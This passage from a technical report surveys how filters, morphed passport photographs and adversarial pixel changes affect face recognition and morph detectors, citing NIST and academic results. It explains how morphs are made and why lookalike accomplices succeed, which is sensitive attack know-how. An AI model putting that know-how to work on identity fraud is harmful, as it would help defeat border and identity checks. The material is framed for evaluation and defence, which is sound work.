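| Sunglasses, 95% opaque | 89.1% | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Sunglasses, fully opaque | 88.5% | 14.4% | 5.0% |

Covering the eyes affected recognition most, and colour had little effect. The detector failed to find a face more often with the clear glasses than with the sunglasses, perhaps because some people already wore real glasses underneath. The error rates exclude photographs in which the detector found no face, so they understate how much the glasses impaired recognition.

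Hedman and colleagues then trained a network to remove the sunglasses. This halved the error rates for the 95% opaque pair, to 6.0% and 2.2%, but brought no improvement for the fully opaque pair. At 95% opacity, the 256 brightness levels around the eyes shrink to about 13, which is still enough to rebuild much of the region. Fully opaque glasses preserve none of this detail, so the network has to generate the eyes without it.

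*OpenFilter* (Riccio, Psomas and colleagues, 2022) studied filters meant to make people prettier. The researchers ran Instagram on a simulated phone and applied eight popular beauty filters to Labeled Faces in the Wild. Three recent networks verified 99.8% of the unfiltered pairs correctly. With the worst filter on both photographs, accuracy fell to about 96%. That filter strongly changed the facial features, but it also changed the contrast, hue and exposure. When different photographs of a person had different filters, as they might on social media, accuracy was 99.4% to 99.6%.

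Riccio and colleagues conclude that beauty filters generally do not impair these networks. However, a fall in accuracy from 99.8% to 99.4% triples the number of errors, and a fall to 96% increases it about twentyfold. Riccio and colleagues also note that their method works only on images of up to 512 × 512 pixels, where strong skin smoothing is less visible.

In *Fun Selfie Filters in Face Recognition*, Botezatu, Ibsen and colleagues (2022) applied ten joke filters from five apps, including cat faces, masks and a full Joker face, to 1,441 good photographs. They compared each filtered picture with an unfiltered one. Neither ArcFace nor a commercial system made any errors on the unfiltered pictures. At a false match rate of 0.1%, ArcFace's false non-match rate rose to 0.1% for filters with low coverage, 3.5% for medium coverage and 59.2% for high coverage.

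The results by region look quite different from Hedman's:

| Region covered | ArcFace, failure to enrol | ArcFace, FNMR | Commercial system, failure to enrol | Commercial system, FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0% | 0.6% | 20.7% | 0.9% |
| Nose | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Mouth | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Whole face | 0.4% | 78.6% | 29.0% | 69.7% |

### Eyes, nose or mouth?

Measured by FNMR alone, covering the nose harmed recognition more than covering the eyes. But the commercial system could not create a template for a fifth of the faces with covered eyes, and FNMR excludes those faces. If each failure counts as a rejection, the system rejected about 21% of people with covered eyes, 4% with a covered nose and 1% with a covered mouth. This agrees with the results of Hedman and colleagues, and with those of Karahan and colleagues, who painted black shapes over faces in 2016.

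The eye filters still affected ArcFace least. The choice of filters may explain this. Botezatu and colleagues had only two or three filters for each region, and two of their three eye filters had low coverage, whereas the mouth group included a large mask. Hedman's sunglasses hid the eyes completely. The studies therefore varied the amount of coverage as well as its location, so neither can be used to rank the regions for networks in general. That would require moving an overlay of the same size and colour around the face.

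The studies also differ on how much filters affect face recognition overall because they tested different kinds. A beauty filter is supposed to leave its user recognisable to friends, while a filter that gives the user a Joker face is not. An average over either kind is a poor guide to the effect of filters on the photographs people post.

### One hundred and twenty-five filters

Ozturk, Conwill and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for the Study of the Effects of Facial Filters*, tried to avoid this problem by choosing filters systematically. They collected 326 filters from the American apps Instagram and Snapchat and the Chinese apps Meitu and Pitu. They applied each filter to 30 photographs, measured the share of pixels it changed, and grouped the filters by that share. They then took equal numbers from the groups, which left 32 filters from Instagram, 20 from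 Snapchat, 52 from Meitu and 21 from Pitu.

They then applied these filters to 3,000 controlled photographs of 500 men and 500 women. Each person appears three times, on different days. The researchers ran five recognition models (AdaFace, ArcFace, FaceNet, MagFace and VGGFace) and report the main results for AdaFace, the most accurate. Without filters, its d-prime, the separation between mated and non-mated scores, was 12.66. With one filtered photograph in each comparison, it was:

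| App | Five most harmful filters | Five mildest filters |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.59 | 12.06 |
| Meitu | 8.69 | 10.71 |

The five Instagram filters that harm recognition most all warp the face drastically, while the five mildest may change its colours but don't change its shape. *Impact of Digital Face Beautification in Biometrics*, an earlier study, also found that filters which widen the eyes or thin the nose affect recognition.

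The number of pixels a filter changed was a poor predictor of how much it impaired face recognition. Recognition was worse with Instagram filters that changed less than a fifth of the pixels (average d-prime 7.99) than with those that changed 60–80% (11.37). A colour filter changes almost every pixel but leaves the person recognisable, whereas a warp can impair recognition by changing only the face. Botezatu's coverage measure predicted errors well because all ten filters in that study were overlays.

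The filters affected men and women about equally. The Chinese apps mostly added make-up or changed colours slightly, and the only Meitu filter that greatly altered the shape of the face was also the app's most harmful. Instagram and Snapchat had more joke filters with large distortions. The Snapchat results are less representative, because the researchers could run only a desktop version with 25 filters.

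For the five most harmful filters of each app, the FNMRs were:

| App | At an FMR of 0.01% | At an FMR of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 21.7% | 39.3% |
| Snapchat | 75.6% | 85.0% |
| Meitu | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Pitu | 0.3% | 2.4% |

Ozturk and colleagues print the first of these as 0.217%, but this must be the fraction 0.217, or 21.7%, with a stray percent sign. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a d-prime of 4.59 gives an FNMR of about 19% at that FMR, which is close to 21.7%.

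The table covers only the worst filters, so it does not show how often a typical filtered selfie fails to match. The failure rate depends heavily on the app. One network misses few matches with Pitu's worst filters but three-quarters of them with Snapchat's.

### One filtered photograph or two

Ozturk and colleagues also compared pairs in which both photographs had the same filter. The d-prime values were close to those for pairs with one filtered photograph. However, filtering one photograph mainly lowered the mated scores, while filtering both mainly raised the non-mated scores.

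A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose that unfiltered templates have length 1, and that a filter adds the same vector of length k to everyone's template, at right angles to all the unfiltered ones. If two photographs score s without the filter, they score

s / √(1 + k²) with the filter on one of them

(s + k²) / (1 + k²) with the filter on both

In the first case, one template contains something that the other lacks, so a high score falls, while a score near 0 has little room to change. In the second case, the templates share the filter's contribution, even if they belong to strangers. Here are the results for k² = 0.5, using the invented scores from the start of the report and the same threshold of 0.45:

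| Photographs with the filter | Mean mated score | Mean non-mated score | FNMR | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.6% | 0.023% |
| One | 0.57 | 0.08 | 6.8% | 0.0003% |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.40 | almost 0% | 23% |

D-prime is 6 in every row because the filter shifts and shrinks all the scores together. An operator who knew about the filter could recover the original accuracy by changing the threshold. If the threshold stayed the same, the system would reject more rightful holders in the second row and accept nearly a quarter of strangers in the third. Real filters also lower d-prime, so they must do more than add the same thing to every face. They may hide identifying features or change some faces more than others.

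Riccio and colleagues' results support this account. They used six networks to measure the distance between the templates of 3,000 pairs of faces, and found that beauty filters brought the templates closer together, sometimes by as much as blurring the pictures or shrinking them to 64 pixels did. In their verification tests, three networks performed better when the filters were mixed than they did, on average, when both photographs had the same filter, as expected if a shared filter makes strangers look alike.

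At a border gate, the camera takes an unfiltered probe, so a filter on the passport photograph mainly causes false rejections. When police compare two pictures from social media, both may have the same filter, and then a high score is weaker evidence that the pictures show the same person. None of these studies tested whether somebody could choose a filter to match a particular other person.

### Correcting the template

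If a filter changes everyone's template in a similar way, software can learn to undo the change without touching the photograph. Ozturk and colleagues trained a separate correction for each filter. It multiplies the 512 numbers of the filtered template by a matrix W, chosen to minimise

the average of |W × filtered template − original template|²

over photographs of 700 people, each with and without the filter. Another 100 people served to decide when to stop training, and 200 to test the result. The researchers repeated this with five random divisions of the people. For the five most harmful filters of each app, at an FMR of 0.01%, the correction changed the FNMR as follows:

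| App | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 21.7% | 1.5% |
| Snapchat | 75.6% | 39.1% |
| Meitu | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Pitu | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The correction removed about 93% of the errors for Instagram filters, so most of the information about the person must have survived in the template, but in a form that an ordinary comparison could not use. For Snapchat filters, about half of the errors remained, so those filters either destroy more information or change it in ways that a single matrix cannot reverse.

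To apply the right correction, the system has to identify the filter. A simple classifier could do this from the template alone, choosing among 20 filters and "no filter". It was right every time for the Instagram and Snapchat filters, 89% of the time for Meitu and 83% for Pitu. The mistakes matter little because the filters that are hard to identify also do little harm to recognition.

The system was tested on new people but only on filters it had been trained on. To handle a new filter, the operator would have to obtain it, apply it to many photographs and train another matrix, then repeat the process after any change to the recognition network. Covering even one app would take a lot of work, since Meitu alone offered 460 filters when Ozturk and colleagues made their selection.

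Other researchers restore the picture instead. *MoFRR* (2025) uses a specialised model for each kind of retouching. Botezatu and colleagues trained a network to paint over joke filters. This cut ArcFace's equal error rate from 19.8% to 4.5% for filters with high coverage. For filters that covered the mouth, however, the rate rose from 0.8% to 3.1%, probably because the network painted in the wrong mouth. Correcting the template at least avoids producing a convincing picture of what may be the wrong face.

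Neither approach suits a portrait retouched by hand. BeautyPlus, one of the tools in the 2017 detection study, lets users choose the effects and their strength for each picture, so there may be no other photograph with the same changes from which to learn a correction.

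## Morphed photographs that match two people

A morph is a face image blended from photographs of two or more people so that each of them may match it. Unlike most of the alterations described so far, which make a system reject the right person, a morph makes it accept a particular wrong person. A low false match rate (FMR) does not protect against this.

Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2014), in *The Magic Passport*, introduced the idea with a story about a wanted criminal who wants to fly abroad but cannot use his own passport, so he asks a friend for help. The friend applies for a passport with a morph, a photograph that mixes both faces. If the passport office accepts it, both people can use the genuine passport it issues. According to Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues (2019), in *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks*, *The Magic Passport* was the first thorough study of whether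 commercial systems accept morphs.

For their 2016 chapter, Ferrara and colleagues made 80 morphs by hand. In *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, Ferrara and Franco (2022) tested the morphs on three commercial systems that had done very well in NIST's accuracy tests. Depending on the system, 90% to 99% of the morphs matched both people.

### Averaging two faces

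The usual method starts from landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the lips. If a landmark is at position u in one photograph and v in the other, its position in the morph is

r = (1 − α) u + α v

where α is the second person's share. The software warps both photographs until their landmarks reach these positions, then mixes the brightness of corresponding pixels in the same proportion. With α = 0.5, a mouth 70 pixels below one person's eyes and 62 below the other's ends up 66 pixels below. A spot with brightness 100 in one picture and 160 in the other gets 130. Without the warping, the picture would look like two faces showing through each other.

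Some of that effect remains where the landmarks are missing or inaccurate. Hair and ears can have ghostly outlines, and an eye can have double edges or two reflections in the iris. Removing these traces takes careful work by hand. Newer methods use generative networks, which turn each photograph into a code, average the two codes and generate a new face from the average. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports that Kiran Raja, a researcher in Norway, finds morphs made with diffusion models, a recent kind of image generator, the hardest to detect.

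### Halfway between two templates

Suppose that a network gives two people the templates a and b, each of length 1, with a similarity of 0.1, an ordinary score for strangers. The similarity between a and the point halfway between them is

a · (a + b) / |a + b| = (1 + 0.1) / √(1 + 1 + 0.2) = √0.55 ≈ 0.74

and the similarity to b is the same. This is far above the threshold of 0.45 in the invented example from the start of the report. It is also above the 0.586 that AdaFace needed for an FMR of one in a million in the 1,024-byte test.

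The two templates are 84 degrees apart, so the midpoint is 42 degrees from each. A threshold of 0.45 accepts anything within 63 degrees. Strangers' templates almost never fall that close together by chance, which keeps the FMR low. But the regions that the system accepts around the two templates overlap widely, and a morph that lands in the overlap matches both people. To remove the overlap, the operator would have to set the threshold above 0.74. In the example, where mated scores average 0.70, that would reject about two-thirds of rightful holders.

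A real morph scores lower than 0.74 at a gate because the gate compares it with a new photograph rather than the one used to make it. If the new photograph scores 0.70 against the same person's old photograph and 0.10 against the other person's, its score against the midpoint is (0.70 + 0.10) / √2.2, or 0.54. With a standard deviation of 0.10 for both scores, as in the example, about 83% of such comparisons would pass. For about 68% of morphs, both people would pass at the first attempt.

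An attacker also blends pixels, not templates, and the average of two pictures need not produce the average of their templates. The morph's template may have a component that comes from neither person, such as the effect of a smeared hairline. If this component is half as long as the midpoint template and at right angles to everything else, the 0.54 falls to 0.48. An attacker could instead average the templates and generate a face from the result, but Scherhag and colleagues expect such a picture to fool only the system that supplied the templates.

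The two faces may also be mixed unequally. A picture that mostly shows the accomplice is less likely to arouse suspicion at the passport office, but it is less useful to the criminal. If the criminal's share is 30%, the criminal's new photographs would have an average score of only 0.36 against the morph in this model, compared with 0.66 for the accomplice's.

Scherhag and colleagues give an example from a commercial system with a threshold of 0.5. The two people scored 0.03 against each other, but photographs of them scored between 0.75 and 0.94 against their morph. (Two templates that far apart cannot both have a cosine above 0.72 with a third, so this system presumably uses another scale.)

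### Counting successful morphs

The usual measure of success is the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR):

MMPMR(T) = morphs that score T or more against every contributor ÷ all morphs

The result depends on how many attempts each person gets. In the model above, 68% of morphs succeed if each person has one attempt. If each person has three attempts and needs only one success, 99% succeed, assuming the attempts are independent. Attempts a few seconds apart are not independent, so the true figure would be between 68% and 99%.

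Morphing Attack Potential, a newer measure in the 2025 standard ISO/IEC 20059, is a table showing how many morphs match a given number of probes on a given number of systems. A morph that matches many probes on many systems is the most dangerous kind, since a criminal rarely knows which software a gate uses.

Ferrara and Franco tested their three systems on several collections, using the thresholds that the makers recommend for an FMR of 0.1%. These are the MMPMRs:

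| Collection | Morphs | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2016 morphs | 80 | 98.8% | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| AMSL | 2,175 | 99.1% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| MorphDB | 100 | 78.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| MorphDB, printed and scanned | 100 | 74.0% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| SOTAMD | 2,045 | 69.1% | 50.8% | 46.4% |
| SOTAMD, printed and scanned | 3,703 | 69.9% | 42.1% | 44.6% |

The first two collections mix the faces equally. In MorphDB the second person contributes only 30–40%, and SOTAMD uses both 30% and 50%. SOTAMD has the most realistic probes, taken in a simulated border gate with varied lighting. Its results are therefore the best guide to what a criminal could expect, though a criminal could make several morphs and submit only the best one.

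The share made a large difference, as the geometry suggests. On the digital SOTAMD images, the average MMPMR was 80% for equal mixtures and 32% for mixtures with a 30% share. Printing and scanning the morphs barely protected the systems. On MorphDB, which has the same 100 morphs in digital form and printed and scanned, the average fell from 62.7% to 61.0%.

Morphs of women succeeded about 10 percentage points more often than morphs of men. Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *NIST Symposium*, report that false matches are also more common among women. If two women's templates tend to be closer together than two men's, their midpoint also tends to be closer to both.

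Ferrara and Franco also varied shape and pixels separately. When they moved the landmarks halfway towards the second person but took all the pixels from the first, only 3% of the images matched both people, compared with 94% when they mixed shape and pixels equally. The second person's identity therefore comes mostly from the pixels, which agrees with evidence that modern networks respond only moderately to changes in face shape. Even the unmixed photographs matched the second person 1.1% of the time, about ten times the nominal FMR, perhaps because the researchers had paired people who looked alike.

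### Does accuracy make a system easier to fool?

Scherhag and colleagues note that deep networks are more vulnerable to morphs because they can recognise a person despite changes in lighting, pose, image quality and camera. NIST's results partly support this. Mei Ngan of NIST found in 2022 that the more accurate algorithms tend to be particularly vulnerable, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*. Part of this pattern is trivial, because a poor algorithm that rejects many rightful holders will also reject many morphs.

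Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, give figures for individual algorithms at an FMR of 0.01%:

| Algorithm | False non-match rate | MMPMR |
|---|---|---|
| cybercore-002 | below 1% | 24% |
| tinkoff-001 | 2.4% | 11% |
| visteam_003, general-purpose | 1.2% | 39% |
| visteam_001, designed to resist morphs | 11.2% | 4.8% |

The first algorithm rejected fewer rightful holders than the third and also matched fewer morphs, so accuracy alone does not determine how well an algorithm resists morphs. The last algorithm resisted them, but it rejected one rightful holder in nine, more than twice the rate that the border agency Frontex accepts.

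The invented example helps to explain the connection. Suppose that a better network raises the average mated score from 0.70 to 0.85 and leaves everything else unchanged:

| Average mated score | Threshold | False non-match rate | Morphs that match both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.6% | 68% |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 16% | 7% |
| 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.003% | 95% |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.6% | 44% |

If the threshold stays the same, the better network is more vulnerable to morphs, because new photographs of each contributor fall closer to the old ones and so to the midpoint. If the operator raises the threshold to keep the false non-match rate at 0.6%, fewer morphs succeed, so accuracy does not itself cause the vulnerability. But testers and operators usually set the threshold by the false match rate, and then most of the improvement goes into rejecting fewer travellers.

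This seems to have happened. In 2026 Ngan showed results for five leading developers, including Idemia and Cognitec, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Over seven years their miss rates on ordinary photographs had fallen markedly, while their resistance to morphs had improved little or not at all. At the same workshop, Annalisa Franco presented early research in which face recognition systems were becoming more resistant to morphs. NIST's trend deserves more weight for now because it covers a longer period and named developers.

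### Traces in a single photograph

When somebody first applies for a passport, the passport office may have only the submitted photograph. Single-image detectors look for traces of morphing in that photograph, such as double edges or unnatural noise. They can miss a morph or wrongly flag a genuine photograph. NIST used to call the rates of these two errors APCER and BPCER, but now calls them MACER and BSCER, following the new standard.

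Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of genuine photographs. A University of Bologna detector was the exception, missing only 5% of the morphs in one collection, which was made with a method developed at the same university.

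Printing and scanning the Bologna morphs raised that detector's misses by 49% (probably percentage points). Most of the other detectors instead classified nearly every scanned photograph as a morph, including the genuine ones. The texture and blur of a scan can evidently hide the traces of morphing or resemble them.

Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guide for agencies, say that single-image detectors work on morphs from tools they were trained on but are often very poor on morphs from other tools. Retouching detectors have the same weakness. A group in Ljubljana trains its detector, SelfMAD, without morphs, using photographs with artificial traces like those morphing leaves. The group reports that this improves results on unfamiliar morphs.

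Biometric Update's *Morph attack assessment platform image quality research results encouraging* describes more encouraging results on other benchmarks, from tests of 34 single-image detectors from iMARS, an EU project. On every benchmark, the project met its target of a false alarm rate below 8% with no more than 10% of morphs missed. But a false alarm rate just under 8% would wrongly flag almost 800 of every 10,000 honest applicants.

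### A second, trusted photograph

A border gate takes its own photograph of the traveller, so it has one picture that nobody has morphed. Differential detectors compare this live photograph with the one in the passport. They usually build on face recognition networks and use information about identity, so they depend less on the traces left by a particular morphing tool.

In the model above, a genuine passport photograph scores 0.70 on average against the live one, and an equal morph scores 0.54. Ageing or bad light can also lower a genuine photograph's score to 0.54, so the score alone is weak evidence of morphing. A detector that uses both templates can in principle do better, because morphing shifts the traveller's template towards another real face.

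NIST's results on a set of 323 high-quality morphs made by hand show how much the second photograph helps. These are the percentages that the best detectors missed at a false alarm rate of 1%:

| Date | Best single-image detector | Best differential detector |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 100% | 100% |
| September 2021 | 98.5% | 100% |
| November 2022 | 95.4% | 35.7% |

The improvement in 2022 came from one detector, made by the German company secunet. Across all of NIST's morph collections, it missed between 9% and 36% of the morphs. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, however, it missed every morph.

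The rates have since improved further. The leading differential detector that Ngan used as an example in 2026 catches about 72% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. secunet says that its detector catches 82% of the handmade morphs at about that rate, and 94% at a false alarm rate of about 4%. The 72% and 82% figures may differ because they come from different detectors or different sets of morphs. On *FATE MORPH*, its page of current results, NIST now ranks detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, which is closer to what would be workable at a busy gate.

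A live photograph helps less when the person at the gate is the accomplice, whose face usually dominates the morph. In the model, an accomplice with a 70% share of the morph would score 0.66 on average, just below the 0.70 of an honest traveller. *Improving accomplice detection in the morphing attack*, by Domenico, Borghi and colleagues, addresses this case. Catching the accomplice would expose the passport before the criminal uses it.

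### Subtracting the traveller

Demorphing is a form of differential detection that tries to recover the other face. If the passport picture P is a mixture, then removing the live picture L in the right proportion w should leave the second person:

other face = (P − w L) / (1 − w)

Suppose a point on the cheek has brightness 160 in the criminal's photograph, 100 in the accomplice's and 130 in their equal morph. With w = 0.5, the calculation gives (130 − 80) / 0.5 = 100, the accomplice's value. If the passport photograph is genuine, both pictures have 160 there and the result is also 160. The system then compares the recovered face with the traveller. If they no longer match, the passport photograph was probably a morph.

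The calculation can distort a genuine passport picture because two photographs of one person are never identical. If better lighting raises the live value to 180, a genuine passport value of 160 becomes 140. With w = 0.5, an error in the live picture carries over in full to the result, and an error in the passport picture doubles. The system also has to assume a value for w. A small value leaves too much of the traveller in the result, while a large one can make an honest traveller's face unrecognisable.

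Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, in *Face demorphing in the presence of facial appearance variations*, tested whether such differences cause too many false warnings. They found that false warnings stayed limited except under extreme conditions, which they consider unlikely at a border gate. Newer methods replace the subtraction with a neural network. One of them, the University of Twente's SFDemorpher, was trained on both real and synthetic faces. NIST has added a separate test in which software must recover the original faces from a morph. A recovered face could give an investigator a lead, but like any restored face it may contain invented detail.

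### What to do with an alarm

As with retouching, most alarms will be false if morphs are rare. If ten of 100,000 travellers carry a morph, a detector that catches 72% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1% will catch about seven of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest people. This is why Ngan suggests first running detectors in the background and checking afterwards whether the flagged cases were morphs.

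Ngan and Grother advise each agency to choose its threshold by the risk it faces and the number of cases its staff can investigate. A passport office can set the threshold to match the number of cases its reviewers can handle in a day. At a gate, an agency could skip the test for passports from countries that photograph applicants in person. A service that enrols people remotely might accept many false alarms, because it can invite the flagged applicants to an office.

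If a detector's false alarms make a gate reject too many travellers, they suggest that the agency might make the face recognition slightly less strict. They acknowledge that this lets in more impostors. As the table of thresholds shows, it would also let more morphs past the face recognition, and the detector would have to catch them. Skipping the detector for low-risk passports seems the better choice.

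The investigation starts with simple checks, in which an officer can look for double edges and compare moles, scars and the shape of the ears, although surgery or make-up can explain a missing mole. A digital file may record the date, the camera or the name of a morphing program, unless the attacker has removed this information. Some passports also hold fingerprints, which the office usually takes in person, so an officer can check them without relying on the photograph.

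At the border, the officer can take a second, better photograph of the traveller. It should match the first very well, and match the passport photograph more closely than the first did. If the passport photograph is fairly recent and the second photograph's score against it is still much lower than usual, that may be evidence of a morph.

A passport office can also search its database of earlier applicants. When someone renews a passport with a genuine photograph, the search should return that person's old photographs with very high scores. With a morph, the scores tend to be lower but still high, and the search may also return the other person in the morph. In NIST's tests, this method worked for renewals with few false alarms, but it did not work for new applications when neither person was in the database.

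### What people notice

The Bologna questionnaire suggested that border guards are no better at spotting morphs than biometrics researchers. At the 2026 workshop, David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde reported that untrained members of the public accepted just over two-thirds of equal morphs as photographs of the fraudster. Telling them what morphs are lowered that rate by only 10%. Whether this means percentage points or a tenth of the original rate, they still accepted more than half. Robertson added that other studies had found no advantage for people whose job involves checking faces.

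Morphs are much easier to notice when the viewer knows the people in them. Grother, Ngan and Watson show a morph of George W. Bush and Barack Obama in which most viewers will see both men. An officer who knows neither person in a morph sees an ordinary stranger. According to Ngan and Grother, morphs of a man and a woman are easier to notice, while those of people of the same sex and similar age and race are much harder, and those of siblings or twins are harder still. A criminal with a choice of accomplices would therefore pick a lookalike, which also makes the morph more likely to fool the software.

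Robertson recommends choosing officers who are super-recognisers, people with a natural talent for recognising unfamiliar faces. The Norwegian ID Centre has developed a course on morphs for government staff. A brief explanation had a small effect, so agencies should test whether longer training works before they rely on it.

### Known cases

In 2018 a member of a German activist group obtained a passport using a photograph that combined the applicant's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. This showed that a passport office would accept a morph, but not that smugglers were using them.

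The first well-documented criminal cases come from Slovenia. Matjaž Torkar, a police officer there, told a NIST conference in 2022 that they seem to have begun in 2020, when officers caught several passengers on the same flight. The passengers had already passed through electronic gates, and a Polish border guard caught one of them. They wanted to seek refugee status in Canada and had paid between €15,000 and €30,000. By the time of the talk, Slovenia had found more than 40 cases.

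Grother, Ngan and Watson also cite a 2020 talk that gave a count of over 1,000 reported cases across the EU. Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem* describes a poll of a conference audience that year, in which 61% said that their country or organisation had detected between one and ten morphs in five years, and 15% said more than 500. Several respondents may have been reporting the same cases, so the answers cannot be added up.

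Nobody knows how many morphs are in circulation, because a morph that fools both the gate and the officer goes unrecorded. Ngan and Grother say that the known cases were found through traditional border and immigration work.

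## Face swaps and optimised pixel changes

Compression and blur change a picture the same way regardless of which software later compares it. An attacker can instead search for the pixel changes that move the similarity score most. A system that handles ordinary damage well may therefore still fail on these optimised perturbations, which people can barely see. Face swaps, which put one person's face into another person's picture, pose a different threat because swapping software is designed to preserve the features that recognition software compares. In a 2025 test, three commercial services matched between 92% and 99.9% of swapped faces with the person they imitated.

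### Average error and worst-case error

Tests of compression and blur measure an average. The tester chooses some alterations, applies them to many photographs and counts the errors:

average-case error = average of error(a(x)) over photographs x and alterations a

For an attacker, the relevant figure is the error after the most harmful change to each photograph, within some limit on its size:

worst-case error = average over photographs x of the largest error(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

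Here δ is the change to the picture and ε is the most that any one pixel may change. Without this limit, the attacker could replace the picture with one of somebody else.

In a simple model, the two figures differ by a factor of √n, where n is the number of pixels in the picture. Suppose that changing any one pixel by one level moves the score up or down by c. If every pixel changes by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by cε√n. If every pixel changes by ε in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by cεn. For a greyscale face of 112 × 112 pixels, √n is 112, so if random noise typically moves the score by 0.0025, a chosen pattern of the same strength lowers it by 0.28. In the invented example from the start of the report, that would take the average mated score from 0.70 to 0.42, below the threshold of 0.45.

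Real networks do not add up pixels so simply, so the factor of 112 is only illustrative. But it explains how a network can be unaffected by random noise and still fail on an optimised pattern that is no stronger. NIST's finding that compression did not raise false matches also concerns average-case error, because compression is not designed to make a face match a particular person.

### Black grids and optimised noise in 2018

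Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ordinary distortions and optimised perturbations on the same collections of faces. Their five fixed distortions were a grid of thin black lines, noise that flips the most significant bits of random pixels, and black shapes over the forehead and eyebrows, the eyes or the beard area. They used 4,688 photographs of 293 people from the PaSC collection and 858 photographs of 518 people from MEDS, which has better pictures. They distorted a random half of each collection and tested four deep networks and an older commercial matcher. These are the percentages of mated comparisons that three of the systems accepted at a false match rate (FMR) of 1%:

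| Distortion | LightCNN, MEDS | LightCNN, PaSC | OpenFace, PaSC | Commercial matcher, PaSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 60.1 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Grid | 80.1 | 24.6 | 10.1 | 24.3 |
| Bit noise | 71.5 | 29.5 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Forehead and eyebrows covered | 62.8 | 31.9 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Eyes covered | 26.7 | 24.4 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Beard area covered | 70.7 | 38.1 | 22.6 | 6.2 |

Lost detail does not fully explain the commercial matcher's result of zero. About a quarter of the mated comparisons were between two undistorted photographs. At the original threshold, the matcher would have accepted about 40% of those, and so at least about 10% of all mated comparisons. The threshold needed for an FMR of 1% must therefore have risen, presumably because the same black band, like a shared beauty filter, made strangers look more alike.

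Goswami and colleagues tested two kinds of optimised pixel changes on one network, VGG-Face. These lowered accuracy on the PaSC dataset about as much as the fixed distortions did, but had hardly any effect on the MEDS dataset. The researchers concluded that an attacker does not need sophisticated methods.

That is reasonable for somebody who only wants to avoid recognition, but it does not show that optimisation adds little. A black grid is obvious, whereas the perturbations were nearly invisible, so the two were not held to the same limit on visibility. Also, DeepFool, one of the perturbation methods, looks for the smallest change that alters a network's classification, not the change that moves a similarity score furthest. The size of the loss on PaSC is uncertain. The published table lists VGG-Face's accuracy without distortion as 54.3%, but the text reports a drop of 28.1 points for the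 grid, which implies an undistorted accuracy of about 31%.

### The same distortions in 2025

Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, report on a contest that used the grid and the bit noise again, alongside two newer kinds of optimised perturbation. The organisers computed the perturbations on an ArcFace network that was not in the contest, so these had to work on networks for which nobody had designed them. The test used good photographs similar to visa pictures. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded against the two best teams' systems:

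| Attack | Aim | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Avoiding recognition | 71.1 | 73.2 |
| Bit noise | Avoiding recognition | 81.8 | 99.95 |
| Perturbation in patches | Avoiding recognition | 40.6 | 27.6 |
| Perturbation computed at several scales | Avoiding recognition | 14.0 | 20.8 |
| Perturbation in patches | Impersonation | 19.8 | 13.9 |
| Perturbation computed at several scales | Impersonation | 6.1 | 10.9 |

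The crude distortions again did the most harm. However, the perturbation results understate the worst case, because an attacker with access to the system itself could compute a more effective change. The grid and the bit noise also cannot make a face match a chosen person.

Tremoço and colleagues conclude that avoiding recognition is generally easier than impersonating someone. This depends partly on the threshold. In the invented example, with a threshold of 0.45, an average mated score has to fall by 0.25 to cross it, while an average non-mated score has to rise by 0.35. If the threshold were 0.35, the mated score would have to fall by 0.35 and the non-mated score would have to rise by 0.25.

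In a separate part of the contest, the best detector missed 0.2% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean ones. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors either.

### Can compression remove a perturbation?

The winning system blurred each face before recognising it, and other researchers have proposed JPEG compression for the same purpose. Both remove fine detail, which often makes up most of a perturbation. JPEG's rounding can also remove small changes. In the earlier example, with a step size of 16, JPEG decodes a coefficient of 83 as 80. If a perturbation raises the coefficient to 87, JPEG still decodes it as 80, so the change disappears. But if the perturbation raises it to 89, JPEG decodes it as 96, and a change of 6 becomes a change of 16. Compression erases many small changes and enlarges a few, so it works as a defence as long as the attacker has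 not aimed for the changes it enlarges.

The winner's results are weaker evidence for blurring than they appear, because nobody tested the winning system without the blur. Its network was also the most accurate on unaltered photographs, with an equal error rate of 4.1% compared with 12.9% for the runner-up. The runner-up, which cleaned the pictures with a restoration network, resisted the patch perturbations better than the winner did, perhaps because patches contain coarser patterns, which blur leaves largely intact.

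Goswami and colleagues combined smoothing with switching off the parts of the network that reacted most to distortion. On MEDS, this raised LightCNN's acceptance rate for photographs with their fixed distortions from 41.6% to 61.3%, still far below the 89.3% for clean ones.

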